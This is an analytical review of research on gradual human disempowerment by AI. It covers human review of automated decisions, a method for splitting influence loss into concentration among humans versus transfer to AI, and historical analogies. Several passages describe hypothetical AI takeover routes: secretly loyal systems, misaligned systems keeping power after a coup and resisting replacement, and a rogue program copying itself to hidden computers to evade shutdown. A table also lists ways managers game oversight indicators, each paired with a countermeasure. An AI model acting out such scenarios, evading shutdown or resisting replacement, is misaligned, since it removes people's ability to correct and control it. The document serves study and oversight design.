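Many institutions keep a person to approve or reject what an automated system recommends. Courts provide some of the best evidence on what these reviewers do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of the PSA, a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Several other studies in the review found that people often overrode such recommendations.

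Judges who agreed with the tool in 70% of cases might have decided many of them the same way without it, so the figure doesn't show that the tool determined 70% of decisions. There was also no significant difference in the number of errors about who would reoffend between judges with the tool and those without it. To measure the tool's influence, researchers need to withhold its recommendation in a random sample of cases. If judges agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it and a hypothetical 62% when they didn't, seeing it would have raised agreement by only eight percentage points.

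Frequent overrides are evidence that people have influence, but not necessarily that they use it well. *Man and machine* reports that some judges do better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacks. It also reports that black convicts tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the recommendation, possibly because of bias.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers who had AI help with reviewers who didn't. They checked whether a creditor's documents met seven requirements in cases the creditor may win because the debtor never responded. AI help raised accuracy on six of the requirements by between 2 and 10 percentage points. For the date of the last payment, for example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. When the AI was wrong, however, reviewers with its help tended to be right less often than those working alone. The difference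 was small, so they were clearly not just accepting the AI's answers. Reviewers with hundreds of cases a day and a manager pressing them to work quickly might do worse.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, stresses that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If reviewers see one output in five and catch 90% of the errors in those, they catch only 18% of all errors, assuming errors are equally common in the rest. They catch an even smaller share if the system sends them its low-confidence outputs but its high-confidence outputs are wrong more often.

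Firms rarely publish figures like those of the Dutch agencies, but software companies show how far delegation can go. Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* describes a software factory in which many AI agents build and check code in loops. Their work passes through one review gate, and a person is in charge of the outer loop. That person has formal authority over everything the factory produces, but her real authority depends on how much of it she can understand before it passes through the gate, and every added loop leaves her less time for each one.

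### Automated firms that trade with one another

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes an extreme case in a fictional story about a "production web". Managers adopt AI assistants that recommend profitable decisions, then find that the software can direct their staff and do almost all of the managers' own work. Firms that insist on keeping people can't match the prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them either automate fully or close.

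Automated firms tend to deal with one another because they can close deals faster that way. Mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing companies end up supplying each other and needing nothing from anyone else. Their software pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which it learned to do by imitating human executives. Regulators need readable records to follow what the firms do, and even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time the firms start using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

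Each firm in the story has enormous reach and almost no internal human control, so the product of the two is close to zero even though every board keeps its formal authority. Measuring institutions one at a time also has a limit. A board that regained full control of its firm could withdraw it from the web, but the other firms would replace it with another supplier.

Some steps in this hypothetical scenario are open to doubt. The firms would still have owners who want dividends and would need land, permits and courts, which governments control. Part of Critch and Russell's reply is that people built and run the oil industry but find it very hard to regulate. The early steps are easier to believe because they rest on the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

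### Indicators and how to game them

An auditor can't observe real authority directly, but four indicators give useful evidence about it. Managers who want to appear in control can manipulate all of them, so each needs a check.

| Indicator | What it can show | How to game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever change the outcome | Give reviewers a quota, so that they reject harmless cases | Plant known errors and count how many they catch |
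| Review time per decision | Whether anyone could have read the case | Leave files open on the screen, or quote an average that a few long reviews push up | Publish the median, and see whether harder cases take longer |
| Unsupervised spending | How much money moves without a person deciding | Split purchases to stay below the limit, or approve them in bulk | Add up payments by supplier, and count bulk approvals as unsupervised |
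| Ability to run without the system | Whether people could take over | Announce the drill and hold it on a quiet day | Hold surprise drills with the usual staff |

The override rate, the share of an AI system's decisions that human reviewers reverse, is the easiest measure to misread because it doesn't show whether they reversed the right ones. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who finds and reverses all 50 errors has an override rate of 5%, but so does one who reverses 50 decisions at random and corrects two or three errors on average. A falling rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

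An auditor can distinguish these by planting errors. The share that reviewers catch is also a rough estimate of $E$, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers don't know which cases are tests. The auditor should plant them before the system chooses which cases to send for review, so that the estimate includes errors that never reach a reviewer.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI tools that help people find a home, adds another check. It pairs the override rate with how often users open the explanation of a recommendation. People who accept nearly every recommendation and open almost no explanations are probably not verifying anything. An office could track both figures, though staff who learned of this would soon start opening explanations without reading them.

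The ability to run without the system matters because a right to stop it is worth little if stopping does too much harm. Critch and Russell compare a dependent humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. In a milder case, described by Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate can start a project without approval and the boss can halt it later, but halting it does some harm. The boss then intervenes only if the project is doing more harm than halting it would. If switching off a hospital's scheduling system would cost $2 million in cancelled operations, its managers will rationally put up with $1.5 million of bad decisions, even if they have spotted every one. Training staff to schedule by hand might cut the cost of a shutdown to $200,000, which would give the managers more control even if they never switched the system off.

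## Separating concentration among humans from transfer to AI

When a hospital's managers can no longer do without their scheduling software, they have lost influence. Where it went depends on whether anyone can change the software's priorities. If the supplier can, a few people there have gained the influence. This is *concentration*, a shift of influence from many humans to few. If nobody can, the influence has gone to the software. This is *transfer*, a shift from humans to AI systems. Large changes will usually involve both, so we need a way to measure how much of a loss comes from each.

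### Splitting one loss into two parts

A group's share of all influence, $S$, is the human share, $H$, times the group's part of whatever humans hold, $q$:

$$S = H \times q$$

In a hypothetical country, humans hold 95% of all influence, and the least powerful 90% of people hold 70% of the human share. This majority therefore holds 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of all influence. Twenty years later, the human share is 80% and the majority holds 40% of it, or 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of all influence.

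The majority has kept 48% of its original share. Humans kept 84% of theirs, the majority kept 57% of its part of the human total, and 0.84 × 0.57 = 0.48. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum:

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{0.665}{0.32}}_{\text{total loss: } 0.73} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{0.95}{0.80}}_{\text{transfer: } 0.17} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{0.70}{0.40}}_{\text{concentration: } 0.56}$$

Transfer accounts for about 23% of the loss and concentration for about 77%.

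Subtracting percentages would be simpler, but the answer would depend on which change we assume happens first. If the human share falls first, transfer accounts for 10.5 of the 34.5 percentage points the majority lost, or 30%. If concentration comes first, the majority has less left to lose to AI systems, and transfer accounts for only 6 points, or 17%. The average is 24%, close to the logarithmic figure.

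The split explains why the majority's share fell but doesn't show who has the influence now. AI systems gained 15 points, equal to 43% of what the majority lost, and the powerful minority gained the other 19.5. The split attributes only 23% of the fall to transfer because the formula assumes that AI systems took influence from all humans in proportion to what they held. On that assumption, the minority also lost some influence to AI but took more than that from the majority. Reports of the split should also give these gains.

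The result also depends on the group. For humanity as a whole, $q$ is always 1, so any fall in its share is transfer to AI. Because $H$ and $q$ are both shares, the formula does not capture influence that people lose without anyone gaining it.

### How credit for AI changes the split

The example treats the AI systems' 20% as their own. But if an AI system's actions would change with its owner's wishes, some or all of its influence belongs to the owner. The table shows how this changes the split, assuming all the owners belong to the minority.

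| Who gets credit | Human share | Majority's part of it | Transfer | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep all of it | 95% → 80% | 70% → 40% | 23% | 77% |
| Owners get half | 97.5% → 90% | 68% → 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Owners get all of it | 100% → 100% | 66.5% → 32% | 0% | 100% |
| AI systems keep all of it, plus another 30 points that owners hold only on paper | 95% → 50% | 70% → 64% | 88% | 12% |

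The majority's share of influence falls from 66.5% to 32% in every row, so two researchers could agree on how much most people have lost and still disagree completely about whether they lost it to AI or to other people. If the majority owned some of the AI systems, perhaps through pension funds, counting those systems' influence as their owners' would also make the majority's loss smaller.

### Whether owners and officials would stay in charge

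Much of the debate about gradual disempowerment is a disagreement about which row is closest to the truth. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the human share to stay high unless AI is misaligned. His economic argument goes like this:

1. Once AI does all the work, people no longer earn wages.
2. Income then goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI systems can invest it for them.
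3. If AI systems did earn wages, people could quickly build more computers to run more of them. Competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, which would leave them nothing to save.
4. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give it to people.

Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson concludes that economic power would become very concentrated among humans. He makes a similar argument about the state. The few dozen people who lead the most important countries and AI companies would want to keep their power, could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it, and are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He reached this view after a couple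 of days' thought and describes his notes as very rough.

This kind of concentration could happen without anyone seizing anything. In a hypothetical economy where wages are half of all income, a majority that gets 70% of wages and 20% of capital income gets 45% of the total. If wages disappear, its share falls to 20%. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post, discusses an argument that the shares would then stay fixed. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, and nobody can catch up by working or starting a business. Humans would receive 100% of income throughout.

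Kulveit replied to Davidson that legal ownership and formal office might stop giving people real power. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in his name, but he now has no real say in the taxes or how the money is spent. AI systems could likewise collect income in the name of human owners who can't direct it.

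He argues that culture shapes what people want, so having money to buy things doesn't protect them if AI produces most of what they read and watch. People with almost no money can already influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, though he accepts that cultural influence doesn't depend only on wealth.

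They also disagree about whom a government's AI systems would obey. If the systems serve the institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving whatever it does, with no human in real control. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, and he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

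Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, which would undermine the second step of Davidson's argument. The third step is also open to challenge, because AI systems might build a lasting lead despite competition. One commenter points out that some companies do this by earning more than their costs and investing the difference.

Davidson's argument seems right about the loss of wages, which by itself only moves income from workers to owners. It is weaker on whether owners could still direct what they own. But his critics need to show both that owners could keep legal title while losing control and that control would pass to AI rather than to other people.

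### Aristocrats and kings

Historical analogies have the same difficulty. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, gives several reasons why landowners lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution even though they started with most of the capital:

- **New kinds of capital.** Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and knowing how to run an estate was little help in choosing them.
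- **No way to invest in everything.** Most growth came from new firms. Even today, an index fund mainly covers established companies, and an outsider can't buy a piece of every start-up.
- **Leaks.** A landlord who knew what a field would yield could charge nearly all the surplus as rent. He couldn't predict what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.
- **Managers.** Investors know much less about a company than the people who run it, and usually can do little more than stop the worst abuses.

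If the original owners lose just 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they capture less than half of the new value. Even keeping 50% each time would leave them with about 3% of their original share after five rounds.

This arithmetic shows how quickly the old owners fall behind, but not who overtakes them. The aristocrats lost out to other people. The same leaks would cause a transfer to AI only if AI systems could build up their own capital. Millidge assumes they can, but sees little direct economic incentive to create such independent systems. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

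One commenter accepts Millidge's analysis only if nobody finds a competitive way to align AI. The commenter compares a world with aligned AI to an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with 60% of the capital also had 60% of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. These aristocrats would have no trouble with leaks or disloyal managers.

Other commenters object that many heirs of the European nobility are still rich. The reply is that some families, such as the French royals, lost everything, and that heirs could stay rich and still be disempowered in the relative sense if their share shrank.

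Duvenaud uses monarchs to make a similar point in his interview with Wiblin. Kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads who capture only a small surplus. He fears that humans could become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand, and could then lose their property rights.

But kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. As a commenter on Davidson's post recalls, the English beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to those earlier kings. The closest parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering, which is much more like a sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment.

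Persuasion also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and kings and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree that their own power should be reduced. AI writers might persuade people to hand over power in the same way. The commenter doubts this because few writers on the king's side were as witty as Voltaire, whereas people could use AI to produce equally engaging arguments for keeping control.

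Royal power went to parliaments, ministers and voters, so the monarchy's decline is another case of influence moving between humans. It is a reason to take the last row of the table seriously, because it is good evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would gain the influence humans lose.

### When everyone tries to get ahead

Davidson's argument against his own position may be the best case for transfer. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they divert some resources to purposes that no person values. The systems are also so productive that people who use them gain influence relative to those who refuse, while humanity's total share of influence shrinks.

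A game between two firms, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Each cell gives the influence of firm A, firm B and the AI systems, out of 100.

| | B keeps control | B hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | A 50, B 50, AI 0 | A 35, B 55, AI 10 |
| **A hands over to AI** | A 55, B 35, AI 10 | A 40, B 40, AI 20 |

Firm A does better by handing over whether or not B does. It gets 55 instead of 50 if B doesn't hand over, and 40 instead of 35 if B does. The same is true of B, so both hand over, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had done so.

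The split between concentration and transfer depends on when influence is measured. If A moves first, B drops from 50 to 35, and by the formula, 70% of B's loss is due to concentration. Once B has followed, the firms are equal again, and each firm's entire loss is transfer. A researcher who stopped after A's move would have reported a struggle between two firms and missed most of the transfer to AI.

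Davidson's story also explains why people might not stop. They wouldn't be facing death, and many would have come to believe that what they were doing was justified, for example because AI systems deserve the resources. Rival countries might want an agreement but be unable to check each other's AI systems, because a proper inspection would reveal valuable secrets. In the extreme version, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create.

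Davidson finds this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He thinks power will probably be concentrated enough to make coordination easier, and that people could set millions of capable AI systems to work on alignment. The scenario depends on misalignment, so it is consistent with his main claim. His critics, by contrast, expect competition to keep imperfect systems in use even if someone has built safer ones, because the safer ones may cost more or perform worse.

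### What the labour share can and can't show

A falling share of income for workers is one of the most obvious signs to look for. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the income. Domestic pre-tax corporate profits rose 23.4%, much faster than pay, so workers' share could shrink without pay falling.

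AI is not the main reason for the long decline in the labour share. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share for businesses outside farming, which fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. For most of the years since 2010, it was already between 54% and 57%. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI.

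Estimates of labour's share also depend on how it is defined. The headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure than 49.6% because the bureau calculates the share differently. Kulveit and colleagues, using another source, say labour's share of US GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. Anyone tracking the change therefore has to use the same series throughout.

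Even a fall that AI had clearly caused wouldn't show whether influence had moved to other people or to AI. Official statistics have no category for income that AI systems control. They assign all income to people, companies, governments and other organisations, so the human share measured by legal ownership is always 100%. They count the profits of a company whose owners can't change anything its AI does in the same way as those of a company whose founder makes every decision.

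The current figures most naturally suggest concentration among humans, but a falling labour share doesn't prove it. If workers owned all company shares through their pension funds, they would lose income as employees and get it back as owners. But *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's view that the economy favours people who own capital, and that most Americans own too little of it to benefit.

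The number of decisions that AI makes can't separate concentration from transfer either, because it doesn't show whether the AI follows its owner's wishes.

More data could separate the possibilities:

| What to find out | Broad ownership | Concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the capital? | Most households | A few people | Could be either, on paper |
| Who can redirect the income? | Most households, perhaps through funds | A few people | No one, or only within narrow limits |
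| Who could reverse the change? | Voters or savers | Perhaps only the few who gained | No group of humans, even acting together |
| How much do AI systems hold that no human can direct? | Little | Little | A large or growing amount |

The most useful test is whether owners can redirect income. Researchers could look for cases where shareholders wanted a company to pay out its profits instead of reinvesting them, and check whether it did. Suppose workers get half of an economy's income and freely decide how to spend it. If owners can redirect 90% of the other half, humans control 95% of all income. If owners can redirect only 40% of it, humans control 70%, even though the labour share is still 50%.

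The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports that US corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. To use such figures in this test, researchers would have to separate the profits that reach people from those that companies keep, and then find out who decides how the companies use what they keep.

Testing whether the change can be reversed is harder because it concerns events that haven't happened. Davidson assumes that governments could easily tax AI income, but a commenter doubts that it would be any easier than taxing companies. AI systems could report spending on themselves as business costs. If an AI-run company earns $100 million and spends $90 million on computing for its own purposes, it can report a profit of $10 million, so a 50% tax raises only $5 million.

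For the same reason, a search for AI-held assets has to cover not only bank accounts but also spending that serves no human purpose, and property that a person or company owns in name but an AI system controls. The law could make this search easier or harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form, the A-corp, for companies run by AI. In response to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, it argues that AI will become important to the economy anyway, and that humans will still be able to tax it, vote and regulate. Whether or not that argument is right, a public register of such companies would give researchers a place to start.

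### How one can lead to the other

Concentration and transfer can also follow each other, and the change can be hard to see. The research organisation Forethought published *AI-enabled coups* in 2025 about the danger that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could make this easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
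- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems secretly train their successors to serve him, until some of them run a country's weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

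AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person could make concentration look like transfer. If armed drones stop obeying their commanders because they are following one man's orders, observers may think that AI has taken over. The measured human share of influence would then fall, even though humans still held all the influence.

A successful coup might also lead to a real transfer of power to AI. Most people would oppose the leader, so he couldn't easily use them to check on his AI systems while the systems seized power for him. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. One participant in an online discussion of the report therefore finds some reassurance in a coup where the systems hand power to the leader, because it suggests that alignment is working.

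Another participant isn't reassured, because misaligned systems might keep the leader in place for as long as he is useful, for example in dealing with other countries. He and everyone else would believe he was in charge. The participants don't settle whether this would count as a human takeover or an AI takeover.

The tests for crediting an AI agent's actions suggest that if the systems would refuse any order that threatened their own power, the leader never controlled them, and the transfer to AI happened on the day of the coup. Their ordinary obedience wouldn't reveal this, because they would carry out most of his orders as long as he was useful to them. To find out, he would have to give an order they had reason to resist, such as one to replace them, and by then it might be too late to gain control of them.

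Influence can also become concentrated or pass to AI slowly, without a coup. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete first by using teams of humans and AI, and only later by using AI systems that work independently. In the early stage, influence would move from people without good AI to people with it. If the humans on the winning teams then contributed less and less, that influence would pass to AI, even though the same people would still appear to hold it.

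A co-author of Kulveit's paper suggests that some people would accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards. Each such bargain would put pressure on others to make one too, because they would need power now to have any later. The figures would show concentration for a century and then a sudden transfer, even though people had agreed to the transfer at the start.

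Neither change has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate a great deal may still be able to replace the AI systems or take back decisions. But if only one person can still replace the systems, everyone else's chance of recovering from a transfer depends on whether that person wants to stop it.

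## Testing whether humanity as a whole controls anything

Giving influence to AI is less worrying if humanity could take it back, but it isn't obvious what humanity can do, or whether it does anything at all. The claim that humanity is in control can mean three different things:

- **Humanity as an agent:** humanity has aims of its own and acts on them, as a company does.
- **Some human or other:** whoever makes the important decisions is a human being.
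- **Joint capacity:** humans could together secure an outcome if they agreed on it.

Suppose a motorway jams every Friday. Human drivers make every decision that leads to the jam, so some human is always in charge. But the drivers don't form an agent that wants a jam, and they could jointly prevent it by leaving at different times.

### Whether humanity is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they think anything is an agent if it has

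1. beliefs, or some other way of representing how things are,
2. desires or preferences, and
3. the capacity to process both and act on them.

A company can meet these conditions without a brain, because it has accounts and market research, a business plan, and managers who act on them. List and Pettit's other examples include trade unions, governments, churches and universities.

Humanity has rudimentary ways of gathering evidence and setting aims. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres said gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Chin and colleagues suggest that the UN acted for humanity when it set the Sustainable Development Goals. But nobody has both the job of comparing humanity's aims with the evidence and the power to act on the result. Chin and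 colleagues accept that humanity differs in kind from a company, because it has no central authority and nobody designed a process for it to notice problems, decide and respond.

A worldwide vote might not help. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities can go round in circles even when every voter is consistent. Suppose humanity splits into three equal blocs over how to regulate powerful AI:

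| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Ban | Licences | No rules |
| Bloc 2 | Licences | No rules | Ban |
| Bloc 3 | No rules | Ban | Licences |

Bloc 3 dislikes all regulation but would rather ban powerful AI for everyone than have licences, which it expects to favour a few big companies. Blocs 1 and 3 prefer a ban to licences, blocs 1 and 2 prefer licences to no rules, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer no rules to a ban. Every option loses to another by two to one, so no option is what the majority wants most.

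In practice, the order of voting would decide the result. If people first choose between a ban and licences, the ban wins and then loses to no rules. If they start with licences against no rules, they end up with a ban. If they start with no rules against a ban, they end up with licences. An AI system that set the order could therefore pick the result without voting.

If voters rank three options at random, a cycle like this appears about 6% of the time with three voters and about 9% with a very large number. Cycles seem to be rare in real elections, probably because most people's opinions line up along a scale. If everyone in the example preferred options closer to their own favourite level of strictness, nobody would have bloc 3's ranking and the cycle would disappear.

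Groups can also contradict themselves when they judge facts. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he owes them only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

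Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for damages and then denies that the defendant owes any. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) generalises it as the *discursive dilemma* and argues that it will arise for any group that declares purposes. He thinks such groups have to make their judgments rational as a group instead of leaving reason to each member. For example, the judges could vote only on the two conditions and accept what follows. The court would then award damages even though two of its three members think the defendant owes nothing, and in this sense a group can have a mind of its own.

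The world's climate policy has the same structure. Nearly all governments have agreed to limit global warming and accept that this requires deep cuts in emissions, but their plans don't add up to those cuts. Unlike the court, humanity has no procedure for making the plans follow from the other two commitments.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. No voting rule that treats all people and all questions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments. So counting everyone's votes isn't enough to make humanity an agent. The result doesn't rule out humanity being one, since companies and courts face the same difficulty and usually cope by making someone responsible for consistency. It also doesn't show that humanity lacks influence, because a group can have the means to act even when its members can't agree on what to do.

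Chin and colleagues say humanity can be in control even without a central authority. They compare it to mathematics, where nobody explicitly set the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but an observer can infer it from what mathematicians do. However, inferring goals from behaviour can make any outcome look like success. Someone could infer from rising emissions that humanity wants a warmer planet, and conclude that humanity is in control. A fair test therefore needs evidence of the goal from before the outcome, such as a treaty.

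### Human decisions that nobody steers

Showing that some human is deciding is much easier than showing that humanity as a whole is in control, but it also tells us much less. It would be true under a dictator who had left everyone else powerless, and it can be true when nobody controls the overall outcome. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Humans had approved every one, but each government was largely reacting to the other, and both would have been safer if they had stopped much earlier.

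The test can also wrongly indicate a loss of control when nothing important has changed. Software already decides which advertisements billions of people see. If control required a human to make every decision, humanity would have lost it when the first such program went live, even though people could still switch the program off or regulate it.

### The objection that humanity never had control

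Arms races are one reason to think humanity never had control to lose. Markets are another, since nobody sets the world price of wheat. The shift from foraging to farming tied people to their land and eventually to rulers who taxed them, but it is hard to find a moment when anyone chose this for humanity.

The engineer Edward Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that humanity doesn't control technology. He calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". He also rejects what he calls *digital creationism*, the belief that technology results from deliberate design. He thinks technology evolves and engineers merely supply the mutations. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boat builders in Brittany can copy only the fishing boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may similarly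 have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did.

Lee thinks this is why privacy laws have achieved so little. They constrain companies, but users go on giving up their privacy even when warned in the small print. He concludes that we aren't losing control, because "we never had control."

Chin and colleagues discuss an even broader version by Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a social system from outside and that people can only disturb it and adapt to how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that their own idea of control is very close to the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing a system and shaping the conditions it operates in. For example, a delivery company can get parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses, without steering its drivers' vans.

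The objection is right that humanity has never had full control, but people can still lose some of the influence they have. Lee himself says that people can nudge technology, and that gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. If so, people have some influence, and AI could reduce it. Suppose people seriously try to change 20 large trends in a decade and succeed with six. If AI later cuts that to one, they have lost five-sixths of their influence over such trends, even though they never controlled most of them.

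Anyone who gives this reply has to estimate how much influence people had before AI, and can't describe the past as a time when humanity was in control. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think that governments and the media were already failing to serve the public, in which case there was less to lose than the argument assumes. Chin and colleagues claim that humanity has "largely been 'in the driver's seat'" throughout history, which is a stronger claim than their argument needs or their examples support.

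Their conclusion about humanity is more modest. No person, company or species ever has absolute control, and partial losses are normal, as when people miss trains or governments lose elections. The important question is whether humanity can recover. Like Boudreaux, they worry about the combined effect of many sensible decisions to delegate, which they fear nobody could reverse. They also fear that humanity could lose the ability to choose its goals, as well as the ability to reach them.

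One of their examples of the second danger is a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. Chin and colleagues argue that even a small bias like this could change what humanity wants if it acted on whole populations for years. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but the company that runs the feed chooses the algorithm, so this influence may belong to a few people and not to AI.

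Chin and colleagues recommend that humanity change its goals slowly and avoid depending on a few AI companies, to keep its options open. They suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance, like those for the world's largest banks. Bank regulators keep their strictest category empty to discourage any bank from growing into it.

### What all humans together could guarantee

Game theorists have a precise way to describe joint capacity. A group is *effective* for a set of outcomes if it has a joint action that guarantees one of them whatever everyone else does. In symbols, group $G$ is effective for the set $X$ if

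$$\text{there is an } a_G \text{ such that } o(a_G, a_{-G}) \in X \text{ for every } a_{-G}$$

Here $a_G$ is what the group's members do together, $a_{-G}$ is what everyone else does, and $o$ is the outcome. This is similar to joint influence in voting, but it allows for the worst the others could do instead of assuming they vote at random.

To apply this to humanity, let the group be all humans and let the others be AI systems. In this invented example, AI systems run hospitals, payments and food deliveries, and people have three joint actions to choose from:

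| What humans do | If AI systems cooperate | If AI systems resist |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the systems on | AI on, services work | AI on, services fail |
| Switch them off at once | AI off, services fail | AI off, services fail |
| Build back-ups, then switch them off | AI off, services work | AI off, services work |

Humans are effective for "AI off, services work", because building back-ups first produces that outcome whatever the AI systems do. Suppose that ten years later, the systems could copy themselves to computers nobody knows about while humans build the back-ups, and then disrupt services. The bottom right cell becomes "AI on, services fail". Humans can still guarantee that AI is off by switching it off at once, but they can no longer guarantee that services work.

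Lee asks whether people can still shut AI systems down. In this example they can do so both before and after the change, but afterwards they can't do it safely. If the systems go on cooperating, nobody will notice the change, because every service will still work. Researchers therefore can't tell what humans are effective for from a record of what AI systems have done so far. They would have to study what the systems are capable of.

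It also matters who moves first. Suppose a rogue program hides in one of two data centres, and inspectors have time to search only one before it escapes. They can find it if they know where it is, but otherwise neither search is sure to succeed. Game theorists use *beta-effectivity* for the ability to respond successfully to anything the others do, and *alpha-effectivity* for the stronger ability in the definition above. If AI systems act faster than people, or can predict what people will do, people can rely only on alpha-effectivity.

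Inspectors who have time to check only one of the two data centres can't guarantee that they will catch the program, but the program can't guarantee that it will escape either. If the inspectors used to have time for both, humans have lost a guarantee without AI gaining one. The two sides can't hold opposite guarantees at the same time, so if humans are effective for keeping services running, AI systems can't be effective for shutting those services down.

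Few outcomes are certain, so a practical version of the test would measure what humans could secure with, say, 95% probability. It would still miss any loss of control that comes from changing what people want. If recommendation systems persuaded everyone that AI should never be switched off, humans would be as able to switch it off as before, but they would no longer want to.

### From capacity to coordination

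Joint capacity is what humanity could do if everyone agreed, so measuring it makes humanity look far more powerful than it has ever seemed to people. By this standard, humans could have ended war at any time in the past 5,000 years. Whether humanity could stop a dangerous development also depends on whether enough people would act together.

Chin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a system *can* do and what it *will* do. A heating system may be powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard, but the room stays cold if the settings never allow full power. They hold that control depends on what the system will do. For humanity, this means finding the smallest group that is effective for an outcome and estimating the chance that it will form in time.

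The size of that group can matter a lot. Suppose ten countries can build the most powerful AI systems, and each has an independent 90% chance of joining an agreement to stop. If a single holdout could carry on alone, all ten have to join, and the chance of that is 35%. If any seven could stop the rest, perhaps because they control the supply of chips, the chance of success rises to 99%. Humanity's joint capacity is the same in both cases. Real countries watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and one refusal could lead to several more.

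Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of groups directly, which could put capacity and coordination on the same scale. A researcher could apply their formula for individual power to the goals a group might attain together.

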